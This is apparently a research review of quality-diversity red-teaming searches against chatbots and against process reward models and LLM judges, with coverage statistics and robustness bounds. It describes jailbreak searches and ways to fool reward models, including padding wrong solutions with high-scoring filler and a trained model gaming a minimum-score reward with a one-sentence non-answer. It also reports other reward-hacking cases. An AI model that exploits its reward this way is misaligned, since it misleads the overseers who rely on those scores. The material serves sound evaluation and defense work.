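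Munshi and colleagues also point out that 64% of the cells MAP-Elites filled on GPT-OSS-20B were severe, compared with 18% for PAIR. This ratio is a poor way to compare searches, because a search can raise it by exploring less. On Llama 3 8B, TAP has a higher ratio than MAP-Elites (98% versus 94%), although it found 115 fewer severe cells.

At least one row of the table contains an error. It lists 173 severe cells for GCG on Llama 3 8B, but GCG's coverage of 7.2% is only 45 cells. The published tables also give different coverage for random sampling on GPT-5-Mini, 9.0% in one and 5.0% in another.

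It is also unclear whether the main results come from repeated runs. The appendix lists three runs per baseline, but the comparison shows no spread. The coverage figures probably come from individual runs, because 13 of the 14 correspond to a whole number of cells, and an average of three runs would do so only about a third of the time. In a separate test with 3,000 queries per model and three runs each, the number of severe cells had a standard deviation of 77 for Mistral Large 3 but only 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A lead of 79 cells on Llama 3 8B could therefore be chance if results on that model vary as much as Mistral's, but not if they vary as little as Sonnet's.

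Coverage may understate how many cells a search tested. A prompt's position on the map depends only on its text, so random sampling should fill about the same number of cells for any chatbot, but it filled 33 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The settings include a minimum score of 0.05 for filling an empty cell, which may explain the difference. A cell could then remain empty because the chatbot refused every prompt there, so MAP-Elites may have tested many more than the 36% of cells it filled on GPT-OSS-20B.

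Language models supply both the positions on the maps and the severity scores. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that people need to check the severity scores, but the positions look doubtful too. For the additional models, the appendix lists the 12 cells with the highest average severity among those where all five models failed. Each axis has 25 possible values, yet 22 of these cells' 24 coordinates take one of just five. Those five values match scores of 0.35, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, which suggests that GPT-5-Mini tends to give round numbers. This tendency might explain some of the bands on the maps, which Munshi and colleagues interpret as thresholds in how chatbots respond to authority.

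MAP-Elites may also have had an advantage because it optimized the same severity score used to count severe cells. When it optimized a standard toxicity classifier's score instead, it found 288 severe cells on Llama 3 8B, about as many as PAIR, and 103 on GPT-OSS-20B, still more than PAIR's 73. The classifier is a weaker guide because it misses harmful content written in a neutral tone, so these results don't show that MAP-Elites exploited the judges.

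A QD-score can be a misleading measure of how severely a model fails. GPT-5-Mini had a QD-score of 213.2, from 452 filled cells with an average fitness of 0.47, but none of those cells was severe. GPT-OSS-20B had 146 severe cells and a QD-score of only 165.8. The highest fitness on GPT-5-Mini was 0.50 for every method tried, including random sampling. The settings appear to give equal weight to the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and to their probabilities. If so, a reply that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.5, and the ceiling is partly a result of the formula.

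The same caution applies to the study's test of defenses. Munshi and colleagues conclude that filters and rewriters placed in front of Llama 3 8B can't eliminate its regions of failure. With the strongest defense, the share of filled cells that were severe fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. This drop greatly understates the defense's effect, because only 27.3% of the originally severe cells were still severe. In the rest, either the fitness fell below the threshold or the new map had no prompt.

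### When every reply gets the same score

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a map of 216 cells, one for each combination of six attack strategies, six text encodings and six length ranges. The search filled only 36 cells and stopped reaching new ones around the 20th of 30 generations. It built prompts from templates around one generic request, so many combinations were probably impossible. The low coverage therefore doesn't show how thorough the search was.

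Fitness was 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply, and 0.8 or 1 for compliance. The search reached 0.8 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically acknowledged the scenario and then changed the subject, and every strategy's best score against it was 0.4. Once a cell held a 0.4, no later prompt could replace it. The score also didn't show which prompts came closest to succeeding.

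Claude may have been robust, or the score may have been too coarse to show progress. The program scored replies by looking for refusal phrases, and a hand check of 50 replies suggested this was wrong about 12% of the time. Mitra also cautions that the search was small, with 30 prompts per generation. The study didn't compare the search with another method, so it can't show whether the archive helped.

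A search of a judge could stall in the same way if the judge only passes or fails answers. Suppose a judge fails a wrong answer 99 times out of 100, and an edit reduces this to 80. A single verdict will usually be "fail" both times, so the search will probably miss the improvement. Averaging several verdicts would reveal it. If the developer can read the judge's internal scores for "yes" and "no", the gap between them, which AdvJudge-Zero uses, would also reveal it. EvoFlint's credit for partial compliance serves the same purpose. Reward models are less likely to have this problem because their scores are continuous.

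A later study by the same researcher, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), shows how much a map can depend on the scoring rule and on chance. It used MAP-Elites to search 288 cells on four generations of Google's Gemma models, three times per model. On Gemma 3, 68.7% of the archived prompts avoided a refusal, but only 33.7% produced a reply the judge labeled harmful. The first version of the paper had counted all non-refusals as successes. A larger judge reviewed 46 replies labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

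Individual categories varied even more. On Gemma 2, the success rate for cybercrime was 11%, 50% or 81%, depending on the run. A developer who ran the search only once could have concluded either that cybercrime was a minor weakness or that it was the model's worst.

### What holds at equal budgets

Reusing prompts from other cells is the best-supported advantage at roughly equal budgets. Rainbow Teaming did better with this feature than without it. In T-MAP's experiment, a search modeled on Rainbow Teaming also did better with it, at least on average. QDRT's gains over GFlowNets are larger and held up over five runs, but they come from combining the archive, several attackers and training aimed at named cells.

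There is only weak evidence that MAP-Elites covers more of a map than a strong attack does. PAIR nearly matched its coverage on Llama 3 8B and covered much more on GPT-OSS-20B. This comparison is especially relevant to judges because PAIR works much like an ordinary attack with many restarts. Each attempt allows at most 20 revisions, so 15,000 queries are enough for at least 750 attempts. MAP-Elites still found more severe cells on both chatbots, a more useful advantage than coverage. Repeated runs and independent judges are needed to confirm this result.

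The large margins for RainbowPlus and EvoFlint can't settle the question, because neither comparison clearly gave the methods equal numbers of queries.

Protecting diversity during a search doesn't guarantee diverse results. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared ways of forming species in ToxSearch-S, with ten runs per method and 2,000 evaluations per run. They found no reliable difference in how toxic the best results were, and the top prompts became more alike in meaning in every configuration.

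## Quality-diversity search against process reward models

The red-teaming searches all targeted chatbots. Shihab and Afrin applied MAP-Elites to a judge, which is the most direct test of the idea so far. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model for mathematics. Mathematics suits this kind of test because a simple program can check the final answer, without the need for another language model.

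### Five kinds of edit at five levels

The search starts from correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Shihab and Afrin took 120 solutions with at least two steps and kept the 107 whose final answers their program could confirm. They attacked these with edits meant to make the final answer wrong. The map has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five levels.

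| Kind of edit | What it does | What the level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Gives a plausible wrong answer with an unjustified, confident ending | Amount of concluding text |
| Verification padding | Adds fluent checks around the wrong answer that provide no evidence | Number of checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | Puts the wrong answer in formal mathematical language | Density of that language |
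| Nearby overwrite | Changes only the final number, to a nearby wrong one | Size of the change |
| Repeated assertion | States the wrong answer several times | Number of repetitions |

For each problem, the search tests one edit of each kind and then tries 40 variations, for 45 evaluations in total. To make a variation, it picks a stored edit at random and either switches it to another kind or moves it one level up or down. The program applies the new edit to the original solution, and the reward model scores every step. Fitness is the exploit gain, the rise in the solution's score when the edit makes a correct answer wrong.

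Shihab and Afrin ran the search twice, scoring each solution by the mean of its step scores in one run and by the minimum in the other. They found 44 exploits with the mean and one with the minimum. The largest of the 44 raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 44 exploits filled ten of the 25 cells, so exploit coverage was 40%. In a smaller run on 67 problems, they had found 16 exploits with the mean and none with the minimum.

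The figure of 44 counts edits, and several edits can exploit the same problem. Only 18 of the 107 problems (17%, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 24%) had any exploit. The gain was above 0.05 on nine problems and above 0.2 on three, so large errors are much rarer than the figure of 44 suggests. But the first search missed at least one large exploit, since a later search of 54 of these problems found a gain of 0.333, larger than any in the first run.

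### Why padding raises a mean but not a minimum

Suppose a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, so the scores add up to $k\bar r$. An edit adds $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$, which add $m\bar u$ to the total. If the existing steps keep their scores, the mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar u}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

The mean rises whenever the added steps score above the existing average. To produce an exploit, the padding must also make up for the score lost when the answer became wrong. In this example, the correct solution has four steps, the wrong answer lowers the last step's score from 0.8 to 0.4, and each added check scores 0.95.

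| Solution | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer and two checks | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer and four checks | 0.825 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer and twelve checks | 0.89 | 0.4 |

Four checks raise the mean by 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.70), or 0.125. The wrong answer lowered it by 0.10, so the wrong solution now beats the correct one by 0.025. Two checks aren't enough. No number of checks can lift the mean above 0.95, so padding of this quality can't beat a correct solution that scores higher.

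This limit probably explains why most problems had no exploit. The largest exploit scored 0.294 higher than the correct solution. Since no score can exceed 1, the correct solution must have scored 0.706 or less. The reward model had underrated it, which left room for a wrong solution to score higher.

The minimum behaves differently because adding a number to a list cannot raise its lowest number. However many checks the edit adds, the minimum stays at 0.4. It can rise only if the score of the lowest step changes. For example, if the lowest step of a correct solution scores 0.5 and its wrong replacement scores 0.6, the minimum may rise. The one exploit found with the minimum must have worked in a similar way, unless it was numerical noise, which is possible because Shihab and Afrin counted any rise, however small.

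The ten filled cells probably represent fewer than ten failure modes. One kind of edit can fill only five cells, so at least two kinds produced exploits. But four of the five kinds add text, and adding high-scoring text raises a mean regardless of its content. Taking the minimum instead of the mean removed nearly all the exploits, as we would expect if most of them had one cause. A developer who counted each filled cell as a separate fault would overcount, much as with BiasScope's overlapping biases.

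### Padding works without deception

Shihab and Afrin at first thought that the added text had to be deceptive. They tested this with five plain edits, each of which made the answer wrong by adding 2 to the last number in the solution. Three of the edits also damaged the reasoning by changing an earlier number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two instead added padding, either empty filler or a restatement of the goal.

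This search found 47 exploits when it used the mean of the step scores. All came from the two padding edits rather than the three that damaged the reasoning. The added text only has to score above the average of the existing steps, so it doesn't need to sound confident or include fake checks.

The control changes what a developer should do. If deceptive wording had been the cause, the remedy might have been to train the reward model to ignore phrases such as "we have verified this". Such training would leave a developer who still averages step scores exposed to harmless-looking filler. (The control doesn't show that damaged reasoning never earns a higher score, because it tried only three simple kinds of damage.)

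### Harder problems and a second reward model

Shihab and Afrin repeated the search on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and on a Llama 3.1-based reward model from the RLHFlow project.

| | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH-500 | RLHFlow, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attacked | 107 | 82 | 107 |
| Exploits with the mean | 44 | 41 | 645 |
| Exploits with the minimum | 1 | 19 | 675 |
| Exploit coverage with the mean | 40% | 32% | 100% |
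| Largest gain with the mean | 0.294 | 0.232 | 0.005 |

On the harder problems in MATH-500, taking the minimum no longer removed nearly all the exploits. It left 19, but the largest gain among them was 0.020, less than a tenth of the largest gain with the mean.

The search found far more exploits in RLHFlow than in Qwen, and covered more of its map, but RLHFlow's exploits were far less severe. The search filled every cell of RLHFlow's map, yet no edit raised the mean score by more than 0.005. If Shihab and Afrin had required a gain of at least 0.01, RLHFlow's exploit coverage under the mean score would have dropped from 100% to zero, while Qwen would still have had exploits on 16 problems. Exploit coverage is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer first decides how large a gain matters.

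Shihab and Afrin also tested whether exploits of one model worked on the other. All the Qwen exploits they rescored also raised RLHFlow's score, and 93% of the RLHFlow exploits raised Qwen's. These figures count any rise, so an exploit that raised Qwen's score a lot may have raised RLHFlow's only negligibly.

The 93% transfer rate is also hard to reconcile with the main results. If it applied to all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 of them would raise Qwen's score, but a direct search of Qwen with the same budget found only 44. The transfer test probably used a smaller selection of edits, but the paper doesn't give the number. The test is reasonable evidence that some edits fool both models, but not that 93% of the edits that fool one will fool the other. The Skywork run failed, so the comparison covers only two models.

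### Equal budgets on a small map

Shihab and Afrin compared MAP-Elites with three other searches, each with 45 evaluations per problem. Exhaustive search goes through the cells of the grid in turn, random search picks edits at random, and single-objective search pursues only the strongest edits. They later repeated the comparison on 54 held-out problems, this time also measuring the best gain per problem in the same way for every method.

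| Search | Exploit coverage, first comparison | Exploit coverage, 54 problems | Average best gain, 54 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Single-objective | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites never beat random search, and exhaustive search did best on every measure, though the gaps between these three are small, at most two cells. MAP-Elites found exploits in more than twice as many cells as single-objective search. This is weak evidence for MAP-Elites, because single-objective search performed poorly and had the lowest average gain, the quantity it was supposed to maximize.

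Shihab and Afrin accept this and do not claim that MAP-Elites is the better search. They value the archive as a record of which kinds of edit worked and which failed. But a developer could build the same record from an exhaustive search by logging the best edit in each cell.

The result is unsurprising once we compare the budget with the map. With 45 evaluations and 25 cells, exhaustive search can test every cell and have 20 evaluations left over. MAP-Elites wastes some of its budget by returning to cells it has already tested. In the run on 67 problems, it reached about 18 of the 25 cells per problem. A search that picked cells evenly at random would be expected to reach

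$$25\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{45}\right) \approx 21$$

MAP-Elites also could not use its main advantage, which is preserving stepping stones for later candidates to build on. In a search through text, a later edit can improve the wording of a stored exploit. Here a new edit inherits only the stored edit's kind and level, which are its place on the map. The program applies the new edit to the original solution from scratch, so nothing else that made the parent successful carries over.

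A larger map would rule out exhaustive search, since 45 evaluations could test less than half a percent of 10,000 cells. But size alone wouldn't help MAP-Elites beat random search. Shihab and Afrin also ran it on an artificial map of 576 cells, where it filled 82% after 1,000 evaluations, about the same share that picking cells at random would be expected to fill. In that simulation, as in the real search, the program could test any cell directly.

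The outcome can be different when a program can't choose which cell to fill. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to look for trivia questions that a chatbot answers wrongly, on a map with 400 cells for topic, length and question word. Rewriting stored questions covered significantly more of the map than writing each one from scratch, especially among short questions. A search of a judge would be more like this if a language model wrote the edits and a program measured which cell each one belonged in. Nobody has run that comparison on a process reward model. The results on 25 cells are therefore evidence against using MAP-Elites for a small menu of fixed edits, but they don't show whether it would help when a language model writes the edits.

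### What fixed tests found without a search

A developer might not need a search. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had already tested process reward models with three fixed kinds of edit that leave the answer unchanged. The edits add steps that restate earlier ones, reorder steps that don't depend on each other, or put phrases such as "clearly" in front of each step.

The tests used solutions that Llama 3 70B wrote for 1,000 problems, about half of them with a planted error. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 solutions. The table shows how often each edit raised the mean step score by more than 10% of its original value.

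| Reward model | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

EST-PRM also shows Qwen's weakness to padding, without any search. The rate is much higher than in the MAP-Elites study, where 17% of problems had an exploit, but the two figures measure different things. In EST-PRM, the padding doesn't have to make up for a wrong answer, and a low score needs only a small absolute rise to grow by 10%.

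More importantly, the fixed tests found a weakness that the archive couldn't show. Reordering steps was the most effective edit against Math-Shepherd and Skywork, but the 25-cell map has no row for it. Shihab and Afrin's search of Math-Shepherd found exploits on only about 2% of problems. A developer who relied on that map might have decided that Math-Shepherd was nearly sound, although reordering inflated about a third of its scores. They don't count a reordered solution with a correct answer as an exploit, but reordering could still help a wrong solution score higher than a correct one.

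The reordering figures are somewhat less certain than the others. Human reviewers judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, usually because a step no longer followed from the ones before it. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would be invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 for any reason. Some invalid solutions therefore probably remain, though too few to explain a rate of 30% or more.

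Edits to solutions can also make a judge's scores a worse guide to correctness without raising them on average. Added steps lowered Math-Shepherd's average score by 0.027, as the padding formula predicts when the new steps score slightly below the old ones. But the correlation between its scores and correctness also fell, from 0.381 to 0.253. A search for the largest undeserved rise in score isn't designed to find this problem.

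The content of the padding may matter more for some models than for others. Neutral filler reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the effect of restated steps, whereas empty filler was enough to produce exploits in Qwen. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

RLHFlow's low rates are not a reason to prefer it either, because its scores had a correlation of only 0.100 with correctness before any edit, compared with 0.434 for Qwen. The tiny gains that MAP-Elites found on RLHFlow may likewise occur because its scores are only weakly related to whether a solution is right.

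### A failure that the minimum rewards

The contrast between 44 exploits and one might suggest that developers should take the minimum. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen model using the minimum, and at first the model looked robust. Making solutions wordier changed their scores by only −0.01 on average. The researchers also optimized strings of up to 100 tokens to raise the score of flawed solutions, but these strings did not raise it meaningfully on new problems.

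Tiwari and colleagues then used the reward model to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. Within the first 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The small model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step for the reward model to penalize. Zhao and colleagues saw a very similar collapse when a prompted judge supplied the reward.

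MAP-Elites could not have put this failure, the most damaging exploit known for this judge, on the 25-cell map. None of the five kinds of edit shortens a solution to an empty opening sentence. Even if one did, Shihab and Afrin's rule against unreadable answers would have excluded the sentence because it has no final answer.

Training against a Skywork model produced the opposite behavior. Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step as the reward, and it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. The trained model wrote elaborate solutions that were mostly wrong. To measure how much of the increase in reward came from style, the researchers had a language model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after the trained model's solutions were reworded.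 Style therefore accounted for 43% of the increase.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies of both extremes, in which models trained by reinforcement learning added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate. It also lists PURE, a training method based on the minimum that reduces reward hacking. The minimum is therefore a useful defense against padding, but a developer who adopts it should test very short answers as well as long ones. This would mean adding a row to the map for edits that remove steps, and counting an answer with no result as wrong.

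### No archive search of other judges yet

No published study seems to have deliberately used an archive-based search against a prompted LLM judge or an ordinary reward model. The closest deliberate attack on a prompted judge is ASA, an evolutionary search described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which is designed to find a working attack rather than fill an archive with varied ones. ASA combines and alters parts of a prompt, such as the instruction and the context, until the judge's verdict changes. A run with 50 candidates and 20 generations takes about 1,000 queries.

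With AdvJudge-Zero, Li and colleagues came closer to mapping judges' failure modes. They conclude that the range of mechanisms matters more for testing a judge than the number of strings or their individual strength. But they sorted their strings by mechanism only after the search. An archive with one row per mechanism would have kept weaker strings from rare mechanisms during the search, though whether it would have found new mechanisms is unknown.

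Quality-diversity search has fooled judges by accident, in ACES and in the early version of Rainbow Teaming. Dharna and colleagues report that in ACES this happened in a test that started the archive with only three puzzles. These cases show that an archive-based search can exploit a judge's weaknesses, but they didn't map them, because the axes described the puzzles and the attacks on the chatbot rather than the judge's mistakes.

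The results on process reward models don't fill this gap because their main finding depends on averaging step scores, and a judge that scores a whole reply once has no step scores to average. Such a judge may still favor long answers, but for a different reason, and taking the minimum step score instead of the average would not fix that.

Dharna and colleagues also retell an older case that suggests what mapping an ordinary reward model might add. A team at OpenAI trained a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model learned to steer every story toward a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who was on the team, suggested that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Training had settled on the highest-scoring subject. An archive with story subject as an axis could have shown whether the reward model also overrated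 birthdays, reunions and lottery wins, before someone corrected its preference for weddings and training moved on to the next subject.

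## What a filled map can and cannot guarantee

A developer who says a search "covered 90% of the map" could mean visitation coverage (the share of cells tested) or exploit coverage (the share with a known exploit). Shihab and Afrin distinguish both from robustness coverage, the share of cells where someone has proved, usually after a repair, that no exploit gains more than a stated amount.

Visitation coverage and exploit coverage can differ widely. On GPT-5-Mini, for example, Munshi and colleagues filled 72% of the cells without finding a severe failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search got any result.

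A developer also can't infer much about robustness coverage from exploit coverage, because the strongest exploit found in a cell is only a lower bound on the worst one there. If the search found no exploit, the cell may be sound or the search may have missed one. Worse exploits than the one it found may also exist, and fixing that one may not stop them.

### What repaired cells guarantee

Suppose a developer has proved that, after a repair, no exploit in a share $\rho$ of the cells gains more than $\varepsilon$. Let $U$ be the worst gain in the other cells before the repair, and $\zeta$ the most that the repair raised the worst gain in any of them, since retraining a judge can make it worse elsewhere. Shihab and Afrin's first theorem bounds the worst gain on the map and the average of the cells' worst gains:

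$$\text{worst} \le \max(\varepsilon,\ U+\zeta), \qquad \text{average} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

It also limits the share of cells with a gain above $\varepsilon$ to $1-\rho$.

Every repaired cell is at or below $\varepsilon$ and every other cell is at or below $U+\zeta$, so the worst cell can't exceed the larger of these limits, which proves the first bound. Averaging the limits over all cells proves the second. Only unrepaired cells can exceed $\varepsilon$, so the share of cells above $\varepsilon$ is at most $1-\rho$.

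For example, suppose the refund judge's map has ten cells, and the developer has proved that in eight of them no exploit gains more than 0.2 points. In the other two, the worst exploit gained 3 points before the repair, and the repair added at most 0.5. The worst gain anywhere is then at most 3.5 points, and the average across cells is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.86. At most two cells have a worst gain above 0.2.

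Only the limit on the number of bad cells holds without knowing anything about the unrepaired cells. A search can't establish $U$ or $\zeta$, because it only finds lower bounds on them. A cautious developer would use the largest gain the scale allows. If a plain reply gets 5 out of 10, the largest gain is 5 points, and the bound on the average rises to 1.16.

### Why 99% coverage can leave the worst exploit in place

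Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing a given share of the cells does not guarantee a proportional reduction in the worst exploit. For example, repairing 96% of the cells need not shrink the worst exploit to about 4% of its size. Suppose each of 100 cells contains an exploit worth 3 points, and the developer repairs 99 cells perfectly without changing the last one. Coverage is 99%, but the worst exploit is still worth 3 points. The same argument works for a map of any size, so no coverage below 100% can by itself guarantee that the worst exploit has shrunk at all.

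They illustrated this on their artificial 576-cell map, whose known severities form a few smooth peaks with a little noise. The simulation reduced severity to 0.017 in every cell that MAP-Elites reached. The last column shows what the tempting rule would predict.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst remaining severity | Tempting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
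| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the search reached about 155 more cells but not the worst one. At 99.8%, it had missed only one cell, which was about nine times as severe as the repaired ones. This was also an easy case, because each cell had one fixed severity that a single test revealed. A cell on a real map contains many texts, and testing one doesn't show how severe the worst one is.

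### A bound that needs smoothness

A worst-case guarantee requires knowing how far an untested attack can be from a tested one, and how much the gain can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin's third result therefore uses a distance between attacks, where an attack is a problem together with an edit that makes its correct solution wrong. The covering radius $r$ is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest audited one. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. If every audited attack gains at most $\varepsilon$, then

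$$\text{worst gain} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

Every attack is within $r$ of an audited attack that gains at most $\varepsilon$, and the gain can rise by at most $L \times r$ over that distance, so no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon + L \times r$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 0.5$, this bound is 0.07 when $r = 0.1$ and 0.52 when $r = 1$. If the measured gains could be too low by up to $\nu$, the developer has to add $\nu$ to the bound.

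Shihab and Afrin put numbers from their search of the Qwen reward model into this formula. They set the distance between two edits at 1 if the edits were of different kinds, plus a quarter for each level between them. They assumed a residual gain of 0.02 in the audited cells and used the steepest change they observed, 0.46, as $L$. Auditing the 5, 10, 15 or 20 strongest cells left $r$ at 1 and the bound at 0.48. The bound fell to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were audited.

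They call these figures diagnostics rather than guarantees because the true $L$ may be larger than the steepest change they saw, and because they counted cells without a known exploit as having zero severity. When they applied the first theorem to the same data, they also used exploit coverage in place of robustness coverage and had no bound on how much a repair might worsen other cells.

The most serious problem is that the distance compares cells instead of complete attacks. Two edits of the same kind and level have a distance of zero even if they apply to different problems, so the formula requires them to have the same gain. But 89 of the 107 problems had no exploit, so the cell with the largest exploit, worth 0.294, almost certainly also contained edits that gained nothing, in which case no finite $L$ fits the data.

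If each cell stands for one fixed edit to each problem, there are 25 × 107 = 2,675 possible attacks, fewer than the 4,815 evaluations the search used. Testing every attack would have given the exact worst gain for those edits and problems without assuming smoothness, but it would not have guaranteed anything about other wordings.

### Are judges smooth?

For free text, counting changed characters is a poor measure of distance. The AdvJudge-Zero tests showed that a single everyday word can flip a judge's verdict. If replacing one six-letter word with another can move a judge's score from 0 to 1, the two ends of its scale, then $L$ is at least 1/6 per character. The bound is then useless unless every possible reply is within six characters of an audited one. Covering replies that densely would take far more audits than anyone could run.

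Distances based on meaning or on a map's features look more promising. Munshi and colleagues assume smoothness only for these distances, and explicitly not for changes to individual tokens. They estimate $L$ at 6.75 for Llama 3 8B. Auditing one prompt at the center of each of their map's 625 cells would leave no point more than 0.028 from an audited one, so $L \times r$ would be only 0.19 if the estimate held across the map.

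However, they also report abrupt changes in harm at certain levels of claimed authority, and small changes that switch GPT-OSS-20B between safe and harmful replies. An $L$ estimated from sampled prompts can miss steeper changes between those prompts. The map also has only two features, so two prompts at the same point can differ in every other way. Guarantees are even harder for a judge that only passes or fails answers, because its score jumps between 0 and 1.

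A useful worst-case bound for a judge of free text therefore seems out of reach for now, but a developer can still estimate how likely an unseen failure is.

### The chance that the next find is new

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch animals in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. One standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many generated inputs.

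Suppose a developer samples replies at random, and a verifier confirms 30 undeserved scores.

| Failure mode | Times found |
|---|---|
| Invented policy number | 14 |
| False promise of a callback | 7 |
| Restated complaint | 4 |
| Flattery | 2 |
| Invented discount | 1 |
| Fake manager's signature | 1 |
| Claim that most customers agree | 1 |

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next find will be a new failure mode by dividing the number of failure modes found exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of finds, $n$. Here that is 3/30, so the chance is about 10%. The reasoning is that three of the 30 finds have a failure mode that doesn't appear among the other 29, so each of those three would have been new if it had come last.

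A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of failure modes from the number found so far, $S$, and the number found exactly twice, $f_2$:

$$S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 7 + \frac{29}{30}\cdot\frac{9}{2} \approx 11$$

This suggests that about four are missing, but the estimate is fragile. If the next find were a second fake signature, the estimated total would drop to about 8.

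Even with much more data, the estimated total can be unreliable. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. The Chao1 estimate was about 6,370 paths in total, of which AFL had found 78%. After a week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408. By that figure, AFL had found 91% of the paths after 12 hours.

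Both estimates depend on which finds count as the same failure mode. If the developer counted each of 14 invented policy numbers as its own failure mode, the Good–Turing estimate would rise from 10% to 57%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in wearable-sensor data. Dividing 14 activities into 78 categories by sensor angle and intensity of movement put a larger share of the data in categories with few examples. Merging categories has the opposite effect, so a coarse map understates what is missing.

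The estimate can also be too high when one input belongs to several categories. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose first run reaches 23 pieces of code. Dividing 23 by one run gives 23, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. In their tests, this cut the median error to a fifth. A developer should likewise count a reply only once, even if it shows three new tricks.

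### Why a guided search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every draw is independent and comes from the same distribution. MAP-Elites breaks this assumption because it builds new candidates from ones it found earlier. Suppose it stores the reply with the fake signature and later uses that reply as a parent. Many of the offspring will also have fake signatures, so that failure mode will no longer count as found only once. If this happens to all three rare failure modes, the estimate falls to zero, even though the offspring provide no information about the failure modes the search hasn't found.

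Counting only the stored elites causes the opposite error. If the developer treats each cell as a failure mode, each mode appears exactly once, so the estimate is always 100%.

Fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs have the same problem, which researchers call adaptive bias. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the desired level of risk.

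One proposed solution is to wait until the number of categories seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The still-unconfirmed hypothesis is that the guidance then makes little difference. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this by comparing guided fuzzers with purely random ones, which have no adaptive bias.

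Another option is to correct for the bias afterwards. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which ecologists use when they have sampled some places more heavily than others. It divides each find's count by its probability of being sampled, so a find ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. But when a language model rewrites stored replies, nobody knows these probabilities.

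### A separate random sample

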